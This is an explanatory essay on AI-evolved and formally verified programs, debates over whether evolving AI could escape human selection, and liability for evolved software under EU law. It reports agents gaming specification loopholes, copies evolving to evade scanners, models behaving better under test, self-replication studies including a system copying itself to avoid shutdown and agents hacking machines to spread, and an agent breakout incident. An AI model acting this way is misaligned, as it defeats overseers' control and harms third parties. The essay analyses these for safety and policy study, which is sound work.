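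In three dimensions, one of its constructions works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its size is at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

For p = 5, this allows 53 of the 125 points. The first two terms match the best earlier result, so only the smaller terms improve.

The researchers gave AlphaEvolve's program to Deep Think, which derived a formula for the size of the set and a proof that the construction works. They compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes, which gave them some confidence in the proofs, but not certainty. In one case, they therefore had another system, AlphaProof, turn the written proof into a Lean proof. Although the argument was long, this was possible because it was fairly elementary and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything it needed.

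The two automatic checks both failed in four dimensions, where the argument was harder and the researchers would have benefited most from them. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, and AlphaProof couldn't handle it. The proof also gave only an approximate formula for the size, so the researchers couldn't compare it with exact counts. They had to check the proof by hand, and did the same for a construction in five dimensions.

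Georgiev and colleagues found that most of the four-dimensional set matched a published construction, although they hadn't given AlphaEvolve the paper containing it. They could explain the result but couldn't verify it in Lean.

### Verified code for a medical device

In a proof pipeline like this one, the proof comes after the search. *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation* (Samplawski and Cobb, 2026) instead uses the proof as the fitness function. Samplawski and Cobb, of the research institute SRI International, wanted to connect a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in a patient's blood, to a network of medical devices. This required converting the oximeter's data into a standard format for health records.

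The experiment used ShinkaEvolve, with several GPT models writing the candidate programs. Each candidate scored 1 if the theorem prover PVS could prove the required theorem and 0 if it couldn't. All ten runs succeeded, even though this score gives no partial credit. On average, the first verified program appeared in the fifth generation, after about ten minutes and $0.18 in model fees. About 37% of all candidates passed.

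GenProg had struggled with a similar score, but here the prompt included both data formats, a guide to the PVS language and a worked example. The models could therefore often write a valid program without building on partial successes. All ten runs reached essentially the same solution, which suggests that the problem needed little evolution.

The theorem states that for every input in the oximeter's format, the program produces an output in the format for health records. It doesn't require the output to be true. The paper prints one of the verified programs, which would convert a reading like this:

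```
from the device:  oxygen = 127, valid = 0, finger present = 0
in the record:    oxygen = 127%, patient = "Patient/example",
                  time = 1 January 1970
```

The format allows oxygen values from 88 to 100, or 127, which is presumably the device's code for a missing reading. The program copies 127 into the record as a percentage. It also ignores the two signals that show whether the reading is valid and whether a finger is in the device. The patient and time in the record are placeholders because the device's data contains neither.

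None of this violates the theorem. Even a program that reported 98% for every patient would satisfy it. A real reading of 80% would be medically urgent, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the input format excludes values between 0 and 87.

Samplawski and Cobb are right that the output has the required format whenever the input does, but they claim more than they proved when they call the translations correct. A better theorem would require the recorded value to equal the measured one and the program to reject invalid readings. Someone would also have to supply the patient's identity and the time. The final C code comes from a separate conversion tool, so users have to trust that tool as well as the proof.

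### Programs too large to test

In November 2026, Google applied formal verification to programs that nobody can test yet. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) used teams of Gemini 4 agents to look for quantum programs that need fewer resources. Many useful quantum programs need hundreds or thousands of error-corrected *qubits*, the units of quantum information. Ordinary computers can't simulate such programs in general, and today's quantum computers are too small to run them.

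The system works as follows:

1. Researchers write a specification in Lean. It defines the problem, the accuracy required and how to count the cost, but leaves blanks for the program and the proofs.
2. Teams of agents fill in the blanks. They can use simulations, numerical searches or any other tools along the way.
3. A separate verifier rechecks each submission in a clean environment. It rejects the submission if the agents have changed the theorem or its definitions, added an axiom, or left a blank.
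4. If a verified program is at least 5% cheaper than the previous best, it goes into a shared wiki, where other teams can build on it.

The wiki serves much the same purpose as the archive in AlphaEvolve. The agents also met every four hours in online conferences to discuss ideas they hadn't yet proved. Once both the wiki and the conferences were in use, ideas from other teams accounted for an average of 39% of the cost reduction in three scientific applications.

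The cost of a program is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of *T gates*, a type of operation that is expensive on error-corrected machines:

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function | More than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | More than 290 times |
| Energy absorption in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Dynamics of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
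| Energy levels of a drug-processing enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

The largest improvement, for the arcsine, depended least on formal proof. The agents first considered only programs that an ordinary computer can check in seconds, which reduced the cost to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 260 times lower than the baseline. The second stage, which relied on Lean, lowered it by another 11%. Such quick checks weren't available for the other three tasks.

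People could still work out why the new programs were cheaper. In the fusion problem, the program has to repeat a basic step many times, and the number of repetitions depends on how strongly the particles could possibly interact. The earlier method allowed for many electrons crowding together, which physics forbids. The agents found a way to use the fact that at most two electrons can occupy one point on a grid. Each step then needs 1.42 times as many T gates, but the program needs 12.8 times fewer steps. It also uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650, so the overall reduction is about

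(12.8 / 1.42) × (5,650 / 4,338) ≈ 11.7,

which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

The news site Infobae pointed out that the figures come from Google and that the company's announcement mentions no independent evaluation. But Google has published the specifications and solutions, so anyone can recheck the proofs in Lean. Lean can't check whether the baselines are the strongest available or whether the specifications describe the right problems.

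### What people still have to read

The agents found loopholes in the specifications. In one case, they exploited the rule for counting a type of gate and lowered the official count without improving the program. The verifier accepted the proof because it met the specification as written, so Shirobokov and colleagues had to revise the specification.

A specification can also be too strict. The specification for the light-sensitive molecule requires the right result even for states that can't occur in nature, because the earlier method had met that requirement. The agents therefore couldn't save resources by ignoring those states.

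*Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a valid proof that doesn't establish what it is meant to. Three CNOT gates can swap two qubits. An AI agent might prove that a circuit performs the swap, then offer 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 as proof of how many gates it uses. Both proofs are valid, but the second doesn't refer to the circuit. A theorem can also be true only because it covers no cases. For instance, any program is correct for every number that is smaller than itself, because no such number exists. The paper cites an audit that found such empty statements in collections of Lean problems.

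Their own framework requires the proofs of correctness and cost to refer to the same run of the same program. People review the problem and the list of permitted operations, while Lean checks the program. In nine examples, people had to read less than 1% of the code, provided that someone had already audited the shared framework. The percentage would be higher if the total excluded library code that the proofs never use. For an attack on a widely used encryption standard, people had to read 0.09% of 309,481 lines, which is about 280 lines, or about 4,400 if the framework also needs auditing. That amount is manageable, but any of those lines could change the meaning of the theorem.

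A proof about a physical device also depends on the model of that device. In a standard digital model of Thompson's chip, a cell with no path to the output can't affect the output. Lean could verify that statement, even though some of these cells did affect the output of the real circuit. Google's proofs similarly assume ideal error-corrected gates. They don't yet cover the error correction or the physical layout of the qubits, which engineers will have to verify separately before they can rely on these programs.

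## Could evolving software escape human selection?

People can discard an evolved program they can't verify, as long as they decide which programs run and which get copied. Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have debated whether AI systems could escape that control and evolve on their own.

### What evolution requires

*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. If we list copying separately, there are four: replication, variation, heredity and selection.

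The conditions don't specify who does the copying and selecting. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the biologist Rob Brooks concludes that AI already meets them, because people copy models, the models differ, and people tend to reuse the ones that perform well. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* applies a stricter test, under which computers can't evolve into successors to humans unless they copy themselves completely without human help and keep getting better at it.

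| | Replication | Variation and heredity | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra's programs | Copy themselves | Copying errors, which offspring inherit | Competition for memory and processor time |
| Most computer viruses | Copy themselves | None, unless a person rewrites the virus | Antivirus software and users |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Automatic, on computers that people provide | Agents edit their own code, and children keep the edits | Benchmarks that people chose |
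| Commercial language models | Companies and users copy them | Engineers design and train new versions | Companies, customers and regulators |

Of these, only Tierra's programs meet all four conditions without further human help, and only inside a computer that Ray simulated.

Software might not need to copy itself to evolve. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce. If this also applies to software, long-running agents that modify themselves could evolve to persist without making copies, and a ban on copying would not cover them.

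### Breeders and ecosystems

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS in April 2026. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is the AI researcher behind the naming game. Evolvable AI (eAI) is their term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, describes two ways this could happen. In a *breeder* scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises in an open environment and favours whatever spreads best.

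Selective breeding can also have harmful side effects. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, notes that breeding cows for more milk doesn't make them harder to fence in, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could make it better at deceiving people and escaping their control.

In the ecosystem scenario, Müller and colleagues expect cheating, parasitism and deception, as in Tierra. These don't require great intelligence. The rabies virus has none, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution*, which discusses the ethics of evolving physical robots, similarly argues that robots with animal-level intelligence could do significant harm, especially if many of them cooperated as ants and wasps do.

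AI could also evolve faster than organisms because it can pass on what it has learned. An agent that finds a useful trick can store it in its memory or weights, so every later copy starts with it. Software can also copy improvements from unrelated programs. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that researchers compare this to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from other lineages.

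Boudry and Friederich draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same kind of sharing, arguing that when lineages exchange improvements freely, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction". Bacteria are a good reason to doubt this, since they exchange genes and still evolve antibiotic resistance.

Resistance is also the model for another part of the April paper's argument, that any imperfect control of reproduction selects for ways around it. Suppose there are a million copies of a program, and 100 of them have a heritable change that hides them from a scanner. Each scan removes 99.9% of the others:

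| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Share that are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After one scan | about 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| After two scans | about 1 | 100 | 99% |

The scanner has removed nearly the whole population, but almost all the survivors are immune to it, and so are their descendants. This happens only if some copies differ in a way that protects them from the scanner. Without such copies, two or three scans would probably remove the whole population.

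### The domestication reply

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry disputes that AI is close to the ecosystem scenario. PNAS published a shorter version of his argument in July 2026 under the title *Domesticated, not feral*.

The argument comes from Boudry's earlier work with Friederich. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. In the wild, self-preservation and the pursuit of resources nearly always lead to more offspring. But people often kill dogs that attack humans, or keep such dogs from breeding, so many breeds have become meek. Boudry and Friederich consider current AI domesticated too, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, which edit themselves, reproduce according to their scores on benchmarks that people chose.

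Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that domesticated systems would have the traits their breeders wanted, so there is no particular reason to expect a drive for survival or dominance.

Müller and colleagues object that nobody controls this breeding centrally. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A platform might select for engagement, and a criminal for the ability to attack computers. Boudry compares these people to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops without a common plan. He thinks a single selfish type is less likely to emerge because these breeders want different things. This reasonably addresses dominance, but a program that a criminal has bred to evade security software already has a trait that would help it survive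 without the criminal.

Boudry also points out that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents that write code and use networks, because those agents can affect what gets copied, while a chess program can only choose moves.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that people will inevitably judge complex AI by its behaviour, without understanding what produces it, so rare catastrophic failures can escape notice. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing about genes. He and Friederich had also acknowledged the risk, citing domesticated potatoes that sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

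Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to get past his check on fast replication, fit the domestication argument less well. They copied themselves and he could only reject the results, so they were at most partly domesticated. Still, rejecting organisms based on a flawed test was enough to select for those that passed it.

Müller and colleagues think deception could give AI leverage over people, which might help it gain the ability to reproduce. Boudry replies that language models appear deceptive only because they imitate human text, and that once a model is in use, its future spread doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. But it might before release, because developers decide which models to release partly on the basis of tests. A model that behaves better in tests than in use therefore has an advantage, whether or not it has goals of its own.

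### Does competition already select for selfishness?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had made a stronger claim in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), arguing that competition between companies and between militaries is enough to favour selfish AI, even before any system escapes. Companies that let AI make more decisions work faster and more cheaply, so their rivals have to do the same.

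Agents with weaker limits then have an advantage. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent with the rule "never break the law" can do, and it has extra options. Suppose breaking a law earns a company g, the fine is F, and the chance of getting caught is p. The expected gain is

g − pF,

which is positive when p is less than g/F. If the violation earns $1 million and the fine is $20 million, it pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below 5%. Hendrycks expects companies to copy the agents that do best, and those agents to become more deceptive and power-seeking as a result.

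Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make technology safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it, and regulators enforce it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, costly settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its inner workings are hard to understand, but they see no reason why this would favour selfishness.

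Everyone notices a plane crash, so p in the formula is close to 1 for airlines. The comparison is weak because an agent's misconduct may never be discovered. Competition is therefore more likely to improve safety when customers and regulators can see the harm.

Hendrycks presents his scenario as hypothetical, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how often it operates. Shao and colleagues provide partial support with their finding that agents refused fewer malicious requests after adapting to tasks that ignored safety. This shows that selection by human-made scores can weaken safeguards, but not that it creates a drive for power.

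### How bad would an escape be?

All sides agree that unsupervised reproduction is dangerous. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that compete and reproduce without human control. Boudry finds it plausible that some systems will eventually go feral, through an accident or a deliberate release. Müller and colleagues consider breeding less likely to end in catastrophe than an open ecosystem. They disagree with Boudry mainly about how soon an escape could happen and how much damage it would do.

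Boudry considers computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AI. Attackers and defenders have been competing for decades, and although a new virus may have an early advantage, defenders have always caught up before it infected every computer. He expects well-behaved AI to help hunt down feral AI in the same way.

This record is reassuring about software that copies itself, but much less so about software that evolves. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that most computer viruses have no source of variation. Some viruses do alter their own code, but new methods of attack have mostly come from people. An AI agent that could rewrite itself and pass on the changes would differ from these viruses because it could develop new methods without a human author.

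Boudry also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Müller and colleagues give the less comforting example of cyanobacteria, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. Unlike parasites, cyanobacteria didn't need the organisms they displaced. AI still depends on people for electricity, repairs and new hardware, so for now the comparison with parasites fits better. It would fit less well if machines took over that work.

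### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute separately tests the components of replication, which include obtaining computing power, copying a model's weights and keeping the copy running. In controlled settings, the success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

A model may do well on each step of replication and still usually fail at the whole process. If replication took four independent steps and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all four in only about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). The institute's *RepliBench* (2025) found that the models it tested didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. They could do many of the tasks, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep a copy running reliably.

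Pan and colleagues (2025) tested complete copying in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, and reported success with 11 of 32 AI systems. In the basic test, the researchers instructed the system to copy itself. In another scenario, a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. Müller and colleagues cite this as replication without explicit prompting, but Pan and colleagues had built the situation and provided the tools.

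*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment, in which agents had access to a network of vulnerable machines. An agent succeeded if it broke into a machine and started a working copy of itself there. The open model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 6% to 19%. A working copy could then attack another machine.

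Commercial models improved quickly, from a 6% success rate for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 was installing Qwen's weights, so the new copy was a different and probably weaker model. Any further copies would depend on Qwen's success rate.

Whether such a chain keeps growing depends on more than that rate. If each copy attacks k machines before someone removes it, and each attack succeeds with probability s, it leaves an average of

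k × s

new copies. The chain can keep growing only if this exceeds 1. At a success rate of 33%, each copy would have to attack at least four machines, and at 6% at least 17. Better security can reduce both numbers.

These experiments show only replication, one of the four conditions. The copies in Air and colleagues' experiment received the same software and prompt as their parent, so selection had no inherited variation to act on. *Reply to Boudry* concedes that the observed replication didn't result from evolution, but argues that it could allow the move to an ecosystem. That is plausible, but the step from copying to sustained evolution hasn't been tested outside closed environments.

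One reader of Boudry's second essay saw signs of self-preservation in a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly focused on how the evaluation's scorer worked. Their apparent goal was therefore closer to specification gaming than to reproduction.

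### Novelty and control

Some of the risk comes from the creativity that makes open-ended search attractive. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman ask whether people can control this creativity productively and predictably. A creative search produces results its designers didn't foresee, which can include something harmful that no existing test covers.

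Earlier experiments show that tighter control over which programs reproduce can lead to worse results. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, produced better agents when weaker ones could also reproduce than when it always chose the best one. Safety checks could have a similar effect if they removed an ancestor that would later have led to a safe and useful program. Keeping every unusual variant is also risky, because harmful traits can survive in the archive and spread later.

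Isolation avoids part of this problem. Researchers can let variants evolve freely inside a closed system and inspect anything before it leaves. But they can't give that system full access to real networks, and the inspection still depends on tests. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that artificial life can help researchers study such problems. Ofria, for example, could change the test for his organisms several times without putting anyone outside the experiment at risk.

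### Controlling the copies

Müller and colleagues want complete, central human control over AI reproduction. They also propose that people approve each deployment and that developers track and review modified models, much as biologists track genetic material. Their argument about imperfect control leads them to require complete control, but this requirement is also the plan's main weakness. Control can't be complete for existing open models, because nobody can recall every copy of a model whose weights are already public.

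They defend strict rules with the *precautionary principle*, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, citing countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over rare blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so this dispute matters most for broader rules, such as limits on open models.

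Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators first need a way to recognise an evolving system. They would check five properties:

- It can create copies or new instances of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting its own code.
- Something selects among the variants, such as rewards, market success or survival.
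- It has access to an environment such as the internet, cloud computers or robots.

They also propose that an agent must not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, that people must be able to revoke each variant, and that developers must run shutdown tests specified in advance.

The checklist is more practical than a demand for complete control, but it doesn't fully distinguish breeding from an ecosystem. The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least the first four properties, yet its researchers chose the benchmarks and could stop the run. An assessment would therefore also need to establish who can stop the copying, and whether they could still do so after a copy had left their computers.

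## Who answers for what an evolved program does?

An evolved program can harm someone without copying itself or escaping anyone's control. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that in some such cases we can't fairly hold anyone responsible. He was writing about machines that learn, including software built with genetic algorithms and genetic programming.

### Matthias's argument

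With an ordinary product, people know who is responsible because they know how the product should behave. If someone burns down their house with a candle, the fault is theirs. If the candle explodes, the fault is the manufacturer's, because no user could have expected it. Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
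2. The makers and operators of learning machines can't sufficiently predict or control what the machines do.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.

He adds that society won't give up such machines, so it has to find a way of dealing with the gap.

The second premise rests on his account of how programming has changed:

| Technique | What the programmer still determines |
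|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Every statement |
| Expert systems | The facts and rules, but not the order in which the computer uses them |
| Neural networks | The layout, and what the inputs and outputs mean |
| Genetic algorithms | The symbols that make up a candidate, and their meaning |
| Genetic programming | Not even that |

The programmer is a coder in the first row and, by the last, a "creator of software organisms" who doesn't know the exact code and can't check it for errors. Machines that learn during use are even harder to predict, because they have to try things out and will sometimes get them wrong. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale.

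### Do the premises hold?

The last row of the table is overstated, because people in genetic programming still choose the building blocks, the score and the tests, and decide whether to use the result. Matthias also treats programs that nobody wrote and programs that change during use as a single problem. An evolved program usually stops changing when the search ends, so its developer can test it and sometimes simplify and read it. Matthias's argument fits systems like Autopoiesis better, because they rewrite part of their code while people are using them.

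One of Matthias's own examples weakens the claim about foresight. The developers of a system for diagnosing lung cancer biased it towards false alarms over missed cancers. He concludes that they aren't responsible for the false alarms. But they foresaw this kind of error and chose to accept more of it, a decision they can defend or get wrong.

He also dismisses statistical predictions because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors, but people can take precautions without a guarantee. A program that fails on 1% of inputs and runs once a day will fail about four times a year. Its developer can't predict which days it will fail, but can arrange for someone to check the output.

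Knowing that something might go wrong isn't enough to make someone blameworthy. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, note that travellers know their plane could crash, yet aren't responsible for their own deaths if it does. However, their traveller takes due care and is the one at risk. A company that exposes other people to a risk and skips an easy check is much easier to blame, even if it couldn't have predicted the exact failure.

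The first premise is plausible for blame but not for compensation. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm its defective product causes even if it did nothing wrong. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, so his conclusion covers more than his premises support. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) later proposed five criteria for purely legal responsibility.

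### The main camps

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke sort the replies to Matthias into four camps:

- **Pessimists**, such as Robert Sparrow, think the gap is real and resists any solution. They include Matthias here, although he did call for new moral and legal practices.
- **Solutionists** think people can close it. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that someone in high office could accept responsibility in advance. Nyholm spreads responsibility across the people and machines that work together, and List argues that machines themselves might bear some of it.
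- **Trivialisers**, such as Simpson and Müller, think the gap isn't a serious moral problem.
- **Differentialists** distinguish several gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, are the main example.

Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions. They accept such accidents if the risk is as low as technology allows and no individual bears too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves engineers to decide what counts as safe enough. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying only on the profession's opinion, partly because it can reflect the profession's interests.

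Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke argue that users are responsible for what a machine does, because it has no right of its own to act freely and users lend it theirs. They also expect that holding users responsible will lead companies to build safer machines, presumably because users would avoid risky ones.

### A missing visit

Suppose a software company uses an evolutionary coding agent to produce a program that schedules nurses' home visits. An engineer writes the evaluator, which replays 1,000 past days and rewards short routes that miss no patients. In those records, whenever one address had two bookings, the second was a duplicate. The winning program drops the second booking, which shortens the route, and passes every test.

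A care agency buys the program. Later, a married couple who both need insulin injections join the agency's list. The program drops the wife's visit, and she ends up in hospital.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four gaps could all occur here:

| Gap | What is missing | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone we can fairly blame | Everyone involved may have an honest excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | Neither the engineer nor the agency can explain the dropped visit |
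| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A health authority using the program can't justify its schedules |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to act on it | Nobody thinks that checking for dropped visits is their job |

Reading the code might close the second gap, since the code contains a rule about shared addresses, but it wouldn't settle who is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainable AI is neither sufficient nor necessary for responsibility. For example, we can blame a military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable system that kills civilians, even if nobody can explain what the system did. They want organisations to ensure that at least one person involved in designing or using a system understands its limits and can take responsibility for it.

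The engineer is the strongest candidate for blame in this case. Couples in which both partners need care aren't unusual, so a careful tester would have tried a shared address. The company shares the blame if it gave the engineer no time for such tests. The comparison with a bridge would be more convincing if the failure had required an extraordinary coincidence.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would hold the agency responsible as the user. That seems fair if the agency could easily have compared the number of bookings with the number of scheduled visits, which doesn't require understanding the program. It seems less fair if the company had promised that the program never dropped a patient.

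The supplier of the coding agent is the least responsible, because the fault came from the company's records and score. The supplier would bear more responsibility if it had told customers that programs with perfect scores needed no further checks.

The patient did nothing wrong. If the pessimists are right, she may have nobody to blame, but she could still receive compensation. Matthias himself notes that society uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

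### Compensation under EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Earlier products stay under the old rules, so the two regimes will run side by side, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains.

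The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product, and its preamble makes clear that this includes AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. The software company therefore counts as the manufacturer, although none of its employees wrote the program.

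A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A scheduler that drops insulin visits would probably be defective, even if it had passed every test it was given. The company could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The engineer's choice of tests doesn't affect this defence, and one test with a shared address would have revealed the fault.

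The agency isn't liable under the directive just for using the program, though the patient might have a negligence claim against it under national law. The agency would count as a manufacturer if it had evolved the program for its own use, or had substantially modified the company's version without the company's consent and then put it into service. If both the company and the agency contributed to the harm, the company still owes the patient full compensation.

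The directive doesn't mention search tools. A coding agent used only during development probably isn't a component, because it isn't part of the finished scheduler. If the agent kept rewriting the scheduler during use, it might be a component, and its supplier could be liable for a defect in the agent. The supplier could defend itself by showing that the fault came from the scheduler's design or the company's instructions. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

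The patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. She has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, and the directive helps her in several ways:

- If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the evaluator and its test data. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the company withholds this evidence, if the product breaks a relevant mandatory safety rule, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
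- If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. The last rule could matter most for evolved programs, because even their developers may not be able to explain them.

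The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so Matthias's executive would get no compensation for his missed meeting.

### Programs that keep changing

Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The manufacturer of the adaptive lift can't escape liability just by showing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from software still under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates has such control. According to the preamble, manufacturers who design products capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For injuries, these rules largely close the gap Matthias described, but only in the sense that someone has to pay compensation.

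The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is meant to prevent harm. Under its definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which the preamble explains as self-learning that lets a system change during use. The word "may" means that a system that stays fixed can also qualify. The preamble excludes systems whose rules were defined only by people. That doesn't exclude an evolved program, but to qualify, the program must also infer how to produce its outputs, and it is unclear whether a short evolved formula does.

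For high-risk systems that keep learning, the Act requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs and reinforce the bias. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer specified and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. Specifying changes in advance is easier for a system like Autopoiesis, which rewrites only two functions, than for an agent that can rewrite all its code, but the developer would still have to specify the limits of those changes.

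The AI Act doesn't give injured people a general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud (2026) in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. Claims outside product liability therefore depend largely on national law. In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were divided over bringing back AI liability rules.

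### Which countries are ready?

The product liability directive doesn't apply directly, so each member state has to pass its own law by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the three states that had finished. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress.

Germany was among the most advanced of the twelve. On 1 December, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the new law would cover apps, software and AI from 9 December. Austria was further behind. Its consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government hadn't sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

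The patient's chances will also vary between countries that do pass laws. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), as updated in August 2026, reports that most of the published laws and drafts kept the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft left it out. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents, whereas Finland's would only let them decide how the company presents evidence it already has. This difference could matter for an evolved program, whose developer may have thousands of search logs but no document explaining how the program works.
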